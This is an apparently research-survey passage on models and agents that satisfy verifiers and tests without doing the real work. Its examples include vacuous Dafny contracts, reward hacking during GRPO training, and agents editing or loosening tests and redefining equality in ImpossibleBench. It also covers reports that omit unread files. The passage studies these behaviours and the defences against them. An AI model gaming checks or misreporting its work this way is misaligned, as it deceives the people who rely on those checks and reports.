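The two tests together flagged 39 statements in three existing collections of translations. Of these, 21 were false alarms. The other 18 were either already labeled "incorrect" or found defective by expert reviewers. Two of the collections contain no proofs, so only the trivial tactics could run on them.

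A numerical check found more defects by trying specific values and comparing the two sides of an equation or inequality. In an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' collection, it flagged 41 statements labeled "correct", and all 41 had real defects. Most were textbook errors that the model had translated faithfully. One statement claimed a bound on an infinite series that fails for the ordinary exponential function. The check only works on statements with something to calculate, and it can miss errors at values it doesn't try.

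Mei and Douglas combined these checks with language-model judges and rejected any statement that failed even one. On the same collection, 1.9% of the statements they accepted were labeled incorrect, compared with 4.4% when GPT-5.5 was the only judge. But the combination also flagged 38% of the statements labeled correct, compared with 11% for GPT-5.5 alone, so it leaves a person with much more to review.

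### Whether any guard can settle faithfulness

Porto concludes that no syntactic guard (a check on the form of the Lean code) can settle whether a translation is faithful. This is correct when the guard is used to accept translations. A Lean theorem stating that A implies B is faithful to a paper that proves only that, but not to a paper that proves A and B equivalent. A check that uses only the Lean file must return the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. More patterns or better tactics can't fix this, because the missing information is in the paper.

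Rejecting a translation is easier than confirming that it is faithful. An empty file states no theorem, so a guard can discard it without checking it against the paper. If the Lean statement has a counterexample but the original theorem is true, as with the matrix group, the translation must also be wrong.

Lean can also compare a new translation with one that a person has already approved. Zhang and colleagues had software try to prove the new statement from the approved one, and the approved one from the new one. Each proof had to use the statement it started from, because otherwise any two provable statements would count as equivalent. The software certified 113 of 183 pairs as equivalent and ran out of attempts on the other 70. This method can accept translations mechanically, but it depends on the person having approved the right statement.

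Porto also concludes that human auditing is indispensable. Someone does have to compare what the two texts mean, but human readers are not fully reliable either. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases, and Lean later showed that majorities of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations across the study. In *LEAN-GAP*, one person put the factors in the wrong order when translating a rule for inverting a product, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the mistake. Lee and colleagues use models as second readers in this way, but at least two of the researchers still check every statement before it enters their collection. By the time of their paper, they had finished 430 of the 1,966 exercises.

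## Verified programs whose contracts require little or nothing

A program verifier proves that code meets its contract on every input the contract allows, while a test checks only some inputs. But if a language model writes both the code and the contract, it can write a contract that requires almost nothing, just as it can write a Lean theorem that compiles but doesn't state the intended result.

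### How a verifier uses a contract

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for programs in Rust. In both, a function's contract has two parts. The *precondition*, written `requires`, limits the inputs that the function has to handle. The *postcondition*, written `ensures`, is a formal condition that the result must satisfy. This is a good Dafny contract for a function that returns the largest number in a list:

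```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= result
```

The precondition excludes the empty list, which has no largest number. The postconditions require that the result be in the list and that nothing in the list exceed it, so only one number can satisfy both.

The verifier converts the contract and the code into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic prover. It accepts the function if the prover can show that every permitted input produces a result that satisfies the postcondition. If the code has a loop, the author usually must also supply *invariants*, which are conditions that hold on every pass through the loop.

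Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, describe a maximum function that verifies and is wrong. It might look like this:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

One function returns 0 instead of 7 for the list [5, 3, 7]. Dafny accepts it because the contract requires only that the result not be negative.

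This contract would also make Dafny reject a correct function. The largest number in [−5, −3] is −3, which the contract doesn't allow because it is negative. A retry loop would discard the correct function and keep the one that always returns 0.

When verified code calls a function, Dafny relies on the function's contract and ignores its body. In a larger program, a weak contract can therefore make a caller's verification fail. For example, a caller that needs the result to be in the list couldn't prove it from `result >= 0`. Most of the experiments below use small, separate exercises, where few callers could expose the problem.

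### Contracts and proofs that promise nothing

The weakest postcondition is `ensures true`, which every result satisfies. Omitting the postcondition has the same effect. The verifier still checks that the code terminates and avoids errors such as division by zero, but it proves nothing about the result. A precondition that no input can meet, such as `requires false`, also makes the contract vacuous, because the verifier has no cases to check.

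`assume(false)` has a similar effect but goes in the function body. An `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. If the condition is false, the code after it verifies against any contract, as with contradictory hypotheses in Lean. In Dafny, the statement is written `assume false`.

Like `sorry` in Lean, the statement can legitimately mark unfinished work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) put it where the model was supposed to write code and rejected any solution that still contained it. They also kept models from editing the contracts, because a model could otherwise replace a hard postcondition with `ensures true`.

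A text search can find most uses of `assume`. Deciding whether a contract specifies enough is harder, and many evaluations of verified code omit this check and report only the share of programs that the verifier accepted.

### 99% verified, 2% tied to a specification

Vempaty and colleagues measured how misleading that share can be. They reproduced a method by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in which a model solves a programming exercise in Dafny and software translates the verified result into Python. They ran it ten times per exercise with Claude Opus 4.7, on 164 exercises from HumanEval, 228 from LeetCodeDataset and 1,055 from LiveCodeBench v6.

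They checked the output at three levels.

1. Dafny accepts the program.
2. The program contains at least one postcondition.
3. At least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function from a separate specification file.

The third level is meant for systems that write the specification before the code. It catches code that verifies against a makeshift condition and never refers to the real specification.

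| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt explains much of this. Vempaty and colleagues copied it word for word from the original method, and its worked example has no postcondition, but has a main program with `expect` statements that give the right answer for particular inputs. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model wrote programs with the same structure, so the 1.9% doesn't measure how often a model leaves out a contract without such an example to follow.

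About 93% of attempts on HumanEval also passed its basic tests, although only 55% did on the harder LiveCodeBench. So the typical output was real code with an empty contract, rather than a stub. Anyone who took "verified" to mean "proved correct" would still have been misled about what Dafny had proved.

A contract that fails the third level isn't necessarily vacuous, either. The postcondition `ensures r == 2 * x` fully specifies a function that doubles a number, but it fails because it doesn't refer to a separate specification. A predicate defined as `true` would pass, and so would `MaxCorrect`.

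Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without one, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval, 6.5 on LeetCodeDataset and 9.4 on LiveCodeBench. The two groups may have come from exercises of different difficulty, so this doesn't show that writing postconditions makes code worse.

An early audit of the researchers' own system, VCG, is closer to evidence of a spontaneous tendency. VCG's design requires the final contract to refer to specifications written by one of its seven agents, but about 27% of the components that Dafny accepted failed the third level. In one, the contract required only a non-negative result, the code returned 0, and the real specification was never used. Vempaty and colleagues caution that the 27% cannot be confirmed without the original records and the sample size.

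They then added the third-level check to VCG's retry loop. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second per component, and all 18,008 verified components that VCG produced in the later experiments passed it.

### Verified code that fails hidden tests

Tying the contract to a specification doesn't help if the specification is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues tested this by having VCG write Rust programs in which every component was verified, then running held-out tests on them.

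| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

These failures could have come from a weak specification or from a mistake in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. The totals don't show how common each cause was.

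A program can also pass the tests with a poor contract. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that verified and passed, only 535 (41%) also passed further checks, including checks on their contracts. One check, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into runnable code and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. For the maximum function, it could try the list [5, 3, 7] with the answer 0. The condition `0 >= 0` holds, so the contract accepts a wrong answer and fails the check. Some of the failures came from other checks, such as whether the precondition matched the reference.

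### Weak contracts and trivial ones in Re:Form

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, found that trivial contracts were a small part of the failures in a model trained specifically to write contracts. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add contracts and invariants to unannotated Dafny programs. The models first learned from 3,000 examples whose contracts Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, then trained on 4,500 more programs with reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the better outputs.

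The simplest set-up had two rewards, one for code that compiled and one for code that Dafny verified. The models soon exploited the verification reward. They dropped conditions that were hard to prove and added postconditions that were always true but that a search for `ensures true` would miss. Some were short, such as `ensures 500 <= 5000` and `ensures "abc" == "abc"`. Others were longer, such as a claim about every item in a list that ended in "or true".

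Yan and colleagues therefore added a *subset reward* for contracts at least as strong as the reference. The new contract must accept every input that the reference accepts, and for those inputs its postcondition must imply the reference postcondition. Dafny can prove both relations, so nobody has to judge the contract manually.

The table shows the results on 512 programs that the models had not seen in training.

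| Model | Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Examples only | 48.0% | 26.6% |
| | Verification reward | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| | Subset reward added | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 14 billion parameters | Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| | Verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| | Subset reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Training with only the verification reward raised the 3-billion-parameter model's share of verified programs by 37 percentage points, but raised the share with a contract as strong as the reference by only 4. A team that measured only verification would also have concluded that the subset reward made the model worse.

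One program searches a square grid for a princess, marked "p". The reference contract requires the result to be the position of a "p". The model trained on verification alone wrote a contract requiring only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the width of the grid. This contract is weak but not empty, since it limits the range of the result but would allow the program to return any square.

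The contract from the model trained with the subset reward also covered grids without a princess. Under this contract, the result (−1, −1) means there is no "p", and if neither coordinate is −1, the square contains one. Yan and colleagues call it strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, however, it would also allow the result (−1, 0), which isn't a square, and such gaps are easy to miss even in a contract chosen to illustrate good work.

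Yan and colleagues also sorted 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model by cause.

| Cause of failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak contract | 60 | 52.2% |
| Contract or code that Dafny could not verify | 51 | 44.3% |
| Trivial contract | 4 | 3.5% |

Three of the four trivial contracts were `ensures true`, and the fourth was a statement that something equals itself. The "weak" group may be slightly too large because it includes cases where the software could not parse the comparison with the reference. Even so, weak contracts greatly outnumbered trivial ones.

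The training rewards probably account for part of this result. The 115 failures came from a model already trained with the subset reward, which `ensures true` can't earn unless the reference is trivial too. Yan and colleagues don't report the same count for the model trained on verification alone, so the reward's effect on trivial contracts is unknown. The reward can't fully explain the large number of weak contracts, because weak contracts fail to earn it just as trivial ones do. A contract that covers most of the reference is probably also easier to reach from the training examples than a complete one.

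### Why training on the verdict favors trivial contracts

The reinforcement learning method in *Re:Form* is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each program, the model writes a group of attempts, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

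Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard program, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the verifier and 0 otherwise. One attempt has a trivial contract and passes. The other seven have contracts that specify the task, but Dafny can't prove them, perhaps because an invariant is missing. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The trivial attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or +2.65, and each of the others has an advantage of (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or −0.38.

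Training therefore pushes the model toward the trivial contract and away from all seven honest ones, including any whose proof was only one line short. How strongly it pushes depends on how many attempts pass.

| Attempts that pass, out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

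The trivial contract gets no advantage on an easy program, where every attempt passes, but it gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight when it is the only attempt to pass. Yan and colleagues used groups of four, where a single pass would have an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

Unlike a retry loop, training changes the model, so the next group is likely to contain more trivial contracts, and more of them will pass.

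The subset reward weakens this effect but doesn't always remove it. Suppose verification and the subset check are worth one point each. One honest attempt earns both points, the attempt with a trivial contract earns one, and the other six earn none. The honest attempt then has an advantage of +2.33, but the trivial one still has +0.90. If no honest attempt earns any points, the trivial attempt's advantage returns to +2.65.

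One way around this is to drop the verification reward and keep the subset reward, so that a trivial contract earns no more than a failure. Yan and colleagues tried this with the 3-billion-parameter model. Its programs verified somewhat less often than those of the main version, which kept the verification reward, but its contracts were about as strong. For more than 17% of programs, it found a meaningful postcondition that had not appeared in any of 128 attempts by the model trained on examples alone. The main version did so for about 8%.

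### Default values in a benchmark's specifications

Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. A model has to write code and a proof for each, a task they call *vericoding*. At least one of the nine models they tested solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the main set of Lean tasks.

Language models had translated many of the specifications from one language to another, and they introduced some placeholders in the process. One Dafny task called several helper functions without defining them, and the model that translated it into Verus filled them in with default values. The function for splitting text into lines always returned the word "dummy", and the condition for valid input became `true`. In another task, a function meant to compute a sum always returned 0.0.

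The software that scored the benchmark's quality found default values in 51 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks used in the experiments and 16 of the 2,166 Verus tasks. Bursuc and colleagues also used a language model to compare translations with their sources and catch postconditions replaced by `ensures true` and function bodies replaced by default values.

Even a specification that contains no placeholder can be so weak that a model can satisfy it with one. A Lean task from an older benchmark required a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its specification required only that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the original list and appears once in the result. A model returned the empty list for every input and proved that this met the specification. The proof works because no number is in an empty list or appears in it once, so both conditions are always false and therefore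 equivalent. The same file includes a test with the right answer for one list, and running it would have exposed the mistake.

The researchers inspected five successful solutions for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications behind them were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. They note that these are still valid tasks, but not the ones they meant to set. Because they looked only at successes, the share of weak specifications in the whole benchmark could differ.

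### Asking Verus whether a contract is vacuous

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Verus verifier to check the contracts themselves. Verus tries to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true. If either proof succeeds, the contract is vacuous. Like the vacuity tests for Lean, this method works however the model words the contract.

They applied the check to 13,716 files that five models produced for 762 tasks, using four different workflows. The models had to write contracts as well as proofs. Of the 7,081 accepted files that they could assess, the check flagged 104, or 1.5%. For at least 17 of these, the human or benchmark reference was as vacuous as the model's contract.

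Always-true postconditions were more common among files that failed at the proof stage (4.6%) than among accepted ones (1.4%). Such a postcondition doesn't guarantee acceptance, because Verus also checks for problems such as arithmetic overflow and must verify every other function in the file. In this experiment, files that passed the verifier had better contracts on average.

The workflow with the higher acceptance rate also wrote more empty contracts. With GPT-4o and worked examples in the prompt, a version of AutoVerus adapted to write contracts got 77.0% of its files accepted, compared with 73.4% for StarVerus. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

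Wang and colleagues used two more checks to find contracts that are weak but not vacuous. One uses logical proof to compare the contract with a reference, and the other tests the contract on known correct and incorrect results. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks.

Not all of the other 57.7% were too weak. Some checks did not finish, and many contracts appeared stronger than the reference. Verus proved that 69% of the accepted contracts were at least as strong as the reference. The remaining 31% includes contracts that were weaker and others whose proof attempt failed.

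The check on known results rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. Unlike a failed proof, it can give a concrete counterexample. But Verus proved equivalence to the reference for only 63% of the contracts that passed every available example.

The reference contracts also need checking. Wang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious references for review and found likely defects in 36. One reference lacked a guarantee, and after it was repaired, 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to it.

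### Two programs that meet the same contract

Comparing programs can also reveal a weak contract without a reference. If two programs satisfy the contract but return different answers for the same input, the contract doesn't determine what the answer should be. For the faulty maximum function, `result := 0` and `result := 1` both verify but return different answers for [5, 3, 7].

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *DafnyCert*. Their software makes small changes to a verified program, keeps the versions that still verify and runs them on generated inputs until it finds an input for which one version gives a different answer from the original. The altered program and that input form a *certificate of weakness*, which anyone can check by running Dafny.

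One function was supposed to count how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step was too long. Its contract, which the benchmark had labeled strong, required only that the result be a non-negative number. The software replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the altered one returns 0.

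To certify that a contract is strong, the software writes a short program that calls the function twice with the same input. Dafny then tries to prove, using only the contract, that the two results are equal. If the proof succeeds, the contract allows only one answer for each input.

Silva and colleagues applied both tests to 3,910 methods from two existing benchmarks, Dafny-Synthesis and VeriEquivBench. The software certified 91.3% of them automatically, and the researchers supplied certificates for the rest. In total, 3,323 specifications (85%) were weak. The certificates contradicted the benchmarks' labels for 16.3% of the methods. People had assigned the Dafny-Synthesis labels, and 19 of their 20 mistakes were weak specifications they had called strong.

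Contracts for real systems can also require too little. Silva and colleagues cite an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. IronFleet's code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. In that study, researchers turned off the part that removes duplicate requests, and the system still verified.

A certificate of weakness doesn't always mean that a contract needs fixing. If a function has to return the shortest list in a collection, and several tie for shortest, a good contract should allow any of them. Two correct programs could then pick different lists, and DafnyCert would label the contract weak.

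DafnyCert can also certify a wrong contract as strong. For the maximum function, the postcondition `ensures result == 0` allows exactly one answer for every list, so DafnyCert would certify it.

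## Coding agents that satisfy the check without doing the work

Most programs have no formal contract, so programmers check a change by running tests. A coding agent can run the tests, read the error messages and try again. In many setups it can also write or edit the tests, so it can make a failing test pass without fixing the program.

### Repairs that delete the broken feature

The problem existed before language models could write code. GenProg, an earlier automatic repair tool, started with a program that failed at least one test. It deleted, copied or swapped existing statements, favored the variants that passed more tests, and stopped when one passed them all.

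In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published repairs of GenProg and two similar tools. The overwhelming majority were equivalent to deleting functionality. GenProg had reported repairs for 55 bugs, but the scripts that ran the tests contained errors. Only 18 of those bugs had a repair that gave the right outputs on the tests, and only 2 had a correct repair.

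Suppose a route planner crashes on orders without a house number, which makes one test fail. Deleting the code that handles those orders stops the crash. If no test checks that those customers still get their deliveries, every test now passes. Qi and colleagues found that patches like this had removed features people wanted and opened security holes.

They also built a tool named Kali that could only delete functionality. It found at least as many correct patches as each of the three tools that could also make other changes. None of these tools contained a language model or had been trained to favor easy answers. Accepting any patch that passed was enough to fill the results with deletions, as with the stubs in the earlier retry example.

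Language models can produce the same kind of patch when patches are selected by whether they compile. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 203 C and C++ functions with known security flaws. Collections of such functions often lack tests, so researchers commonly report how many repaired functions compile.

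When software sent compiler errors back to the model, more of its patches compiled, but they became less similar to the fixes that people had written. Some of the patches that now compiled had deleted code, and others had left a placeholder. Dai and colleagues found that leading methods for generating secure code often achieve security by removing functionality.

The compile rate was a poor measure in other ways. About 64% of the compiler failures were not caused by the model. Some of these came from testing a function outside its project, and others from functions whose return type was already missing in the data set. Changing one compiler setting multiplied the compile rate by 1.8 to 2.7 for the same patches.

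A common alternative is CodeBLEU, which scores a patch by its similarity to the human fix. An unchanged copy of the faulty function scored higher on it than every model did. This is a flaw in the measure and doesn't show that the models returned nearly unchanged code. Suppose a function has 50 lines and the human fix changes two of them. On a simple count of matching lines, an unchanged copy scores 96%, while a patch that makes the same fix but also rewords six other lines scores 88%. CodeBLEU also compares the structure of the code, but a small fix leaves most of the structure unchanged too.

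Nepal and colleagues tried a score that covers only the edited lines. An unchanged copy scores zero, and some deletions score almost zero. Other deletions score considerably higher, so the researchers recommend the score only for quick screening before someone runs the code.

### Agents that loosen their own tests

A compiler or a fixed set of tests is outside the model's control, but agents often write tests too. A test of a payment program shouldn't charge a real card, so programmers replace the bank with a *mock*, a stand-in used only in the test. The test sets the mock's responses, then uses *assertions*, conditions that must hold for the test to pass, to check how the program used the mock.

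*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a mock bank times out on the first request and approves the second. A correct program then stops, but a faulty one sends a third request, which at a real bank might charge the customer twice. Both programs report a successful payment, but an assertion that the program contacted the bank exactly twice catches the fault.

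The researchers took 165 test suites for real Java and Python projects and removed the mocks, their preset responses, and the assertions about how the program used the mocks. Six models had to rewrite the missing parts without running anything. Three agents, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, did the same task but could run the tests and revise their work for up to five minutes. All three agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the six models, so the study tested that model both with and without feedback.

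| | DeepSeek alone | Three agents using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Java tests that passed | 44.1% | 71.2–88.7% |
| Python tests that passed | 86.5% | 79.2–96.0% |
| Canned answers matching the originals, Python (F1) | 64.5 | 49.0–50.1 |
| Inserted faults caught, Java | 68.9% | 60.0–70.7% |
| Inserted faults caught, Python | 97.5% | 69.9–89.8% |

The last two rows show results for programs that each contain one deliberate fault, such as a repeated call, a missing call or a wrong argument. The researchers kept only faults that the original assertions about the mocks caught but the other assertions missed. They measured how many of these faults the rewritten tests caught, counting only suites that passed on the correct program.

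On Java, feedback produced many more passing tests, and these caught about as many faults as before. On Python, the agents' tests caught fewer faults than DeepSeek's own. Part of this gap could come from the agents finishing harder suites that DeepSeek alone had failed, but DeepSeek passed most of the Python suites without help, so this can explain less of the gap there.

The researchers also sorted the errors that remained in tests that ran. Without feedback, the most common errors were wrong or missing canned answers, which appeared in about 70% of the flawed suites. With feedback, the most common were assertion errors, which appeared in 67% of the agents' flawed Java suites and 82% of their flawed Python suites. In more than 44% of the agents' flawed suites in each language, an assertion was missing.

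Ning and colleagues report examining 660 suites, 165 for each of the four systems. Many of those never ran, and the percentages fit much smaller groups, perhaps 23 flawed suites for the model alone and 92 for the agents. The figures for the model alone are therefore rough.

The feedback loop can explain the shift. Suppose the program correctly contacts the bank twice, but the agent has written an assertion that requires exactly one call, so the test fails. The agent can make the test pass by changing the assertion to "exactly two calls", loosening it to "at least one call", or deleting it. The loop ends with whichever the agent tries first. The last two options also take less work, because the agent doesn't have to find out how many calls the program should make.

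A missing assertion, like a missing hypothesis in Lean, seldom causes an error, so the feedback gives the agent no reason to add it. A wrong hard-coded answer is more likely to fail a test.

In a task from the open-source project Zipkin, the original test required exactly two calls to a function that reads a version number. Claude Code first wrote an assertion for one call and, when that failed, changed it to "at least once". The test then passed, but it could no longer detect a third call. This output is weak rather than useless, since it still checks that the program makes the call.

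Another agent's test is closer to a placeholder. A mocked function was supposed to return a realistic series of numbers with some gaps, but the agent had it return a series of ones. The test passed because it compared only the lengths of the result and the input.

More time didn't improve the quality of the tests. When the researchers raised the limit from one minute to ten, the average share of tests that passed rose from 10.5% to 92.4% for Java and from 5.5% to 91.4% for Python. But between five minutes and ten, the match with the original answers and assertions stayed about the same for Python and fell for Java.

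### Tests that contradict the instructions

A loose assertion may be an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) leaves less doubt by changing the tests so that they contradict the written instructions.

In one task, the model must write a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. The correct count between 10 and 20 is 2, but the researchers changed the test to require 3, which they call a *one-off* change. In a *conflicting* change, they keep the original test and add a copy with a different expected result, so the function would have to return both 2 and 3 for the same input to pass both tests.

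The researchers made both versions of 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming exercises, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. For the bug reports, they discarded any altered test that passed with the original human fix or with no change to the code. The instructions told the models to follow the written description, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A pass therefore shows that the model did not follow the instructions.

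GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug reports and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting bug reports, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, passed 49%. GPT-4.1 rarely passed any. The more capable models in the experiment generally passed more of these tasks, although the newer Claude models passed fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The rates were much lower on the programming exercises, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off problems. The setup probably explains some of the difference. On the exercises, the models could only submit a function and read the test results, whereas on the bug reports they had tools for editing files, including the tests. Adding such tools to the exercises raised the rate for most models.

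The models used four methods to pass.

- They edited the test. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, reversed an assertion and added a comment explaining why the original could not be right.
- They recognized the test's input and returned the answer that it expected.
- They counted how often the test had called the function, and changed the answer on a later call.
- They changed what "equal" means for the value that the test compares.

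The last method needs very little code. One altered test required an error code to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 wrapped the code in a new type that counts as equal to any text. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```python
class ErrorCode:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

This comparison holds whatever the value is, like the postcondition `ensures true`. But the solution as a whole is more than a placeholder, because to write it the model had to find where the program creates error codes and work out how the test compares them.

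Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes on conflicting bug reports. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their passes.

Some of the passes look less like cheating than others. In one task, the agent had to replace two outdated setting names with newer ones. The altered test required the old name to take precedence when a user supplied both the old name and its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and explained that it kept the program compatible with existing settings. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. Claude Opus 4, which they had asked to look for cheating, accepted the explanation.

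A model reading the full transcript of a run caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the programming exercises. On the bug reports, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. This kind of review therefore misses a large share of the cheating in realistic projects.

### Hidden tests, clearer instructions and permission to give up

If an agent can't see the tests, it can't edit them or write code for their particular inputs. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on impossible tasks close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their normal score on the original tasks. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it could not stop models from writing code that recognized a test's input or redefined equality.

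The wording of the prompt affected pass rates far more on the conflicting exercises than on the conflicting bug reports. GPT-5 passed 92% of the exercises under one of the looser prompts, but 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test, and not to shape the code to fit the tests. The same change cut o3's pass rate from over 85% to 33%. On the bug reports, GPT-5 passed 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original exercises.

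The strict prompt may have fallen short partly because the software didn't let the models stop. After a failed submission, it returned the errors and prompted the model to try again until it ran out of turns. A model that correctly explained the contradiction was in the same position as one that writes "I don't know" when the output must be valid Python. Across all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised the share of original bug reports solved from 80% to 83%, but also raised the pass rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

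Zhong and colleagues therefore let a model that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting the text `flag_for_human_intervention`. On the conflicting bug reports, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original tasks dropped slightly.

The rate for Claude Opus 4.1 fell much less. When a data format allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer, GPT-5.5 used that option, but several small models ignored it. A developer can easily give a model permission to give up, but has to test whether the model uses it, and someone has to deal with the tasks it hands back.

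### Whether harder tasks make shortcuts more common

On the impossible bug reports, models cheated more often when the original task was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because an agent needs to understand a complicated project even to find a way to cheat.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that frontier models' attempts to obtain an answer without deriving it were concentrated on the hardest problems.

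Both results can be true. On an ordinary easy task, as in the earlier retry example, an honest solution usually passes before the model tries a shortcut. No honest solution passes an impossible task, however simple the original bug was, so the pass rate depends only on how often the model tries a shortcut and how often the shortcut works. Shortcuts may well work more often in simple code.

The rates in *ImpossibleBench* measure how often a model cheats when its honest work can't pass the tests. In practice, that situation arises mainly when the task is too hard for the model or the tests are wrong. The rates therefore don't estimate how often agents cheat in everyday work, where most tests agree with the instructions.

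### From passing tests to an acceptable change

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025, but newer ones also pass the tests they can see and fail others. According to The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026), agents in the SpecBench benchmark had to build 30 programs, ranging from a reader for JSON files to an operating-system kernel. Every frontier model passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden tests that imitated real use.

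Many of those failures came from subtle bugs. At the other extreme, one agent wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that stored the answers to the test cases. The table would have passed any check for empty functions because of its length, but it could not handle inputs it didn't contain.

Hidden tests still cover only what their author thought to check. The maintainers who decide which changes go into a project also care whether a change breaks something else and whether others can read the code. METR (2025) therefore had people judge a sample of agents' changes by hand, asking whether the project could merge each one into its main code without substantial further work. The agents never saw the test cases, which made reward hacking much less likely.

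In a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by agents from 2024 and 2025, as well as 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a change is bad.

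METR used the 68% as a baseline. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's changes, for example, the agent's adjusted score would be 50%, because 34 is half of 68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected changes for reasons that included broken core functionality, damage to other code and poor code quality. Most of these changes are better described as weak outputs than as placeholders, and some would need only a little more work. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't write acceptable changes.

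### Reports that leave out what the agent didn't read

When an agent's output is a written report, there may be no test to run. *OverclaimBench* (2026) put 12 agents through five scenarios and compared what they did with what they reported. The agents left files unopened in about two-thirds of the runs, and they did not disclose most of those omissions.

Suppose someone asks an agent to review 20 files for defects, and it opens only 12. Its report lists three real defects and looks complete. The report contains no false statement about the other eight files, but the reader will assume they are clean. Any defect visible only in those files is now harder to find than before the review, because nobody has a reason to look there.

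To remedy this, the software that runs an agent can log which files the agent opens and attach the list to the report. This would catch an unopened file, although an agent can also open a file and not use it.

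## Reasoning that repeats, simplifies or stops on hard problems

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning, or *trace*, before they answer. Training typically rewards the final answer and ignores the steps that led to it. When the model is in use, the validity check is often even weaker and confirms only that the response ends with an answer in the required format. For example, every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model could pass this check on every problem by writing a well-formed trace and answering "42", without making any progress on the problem.

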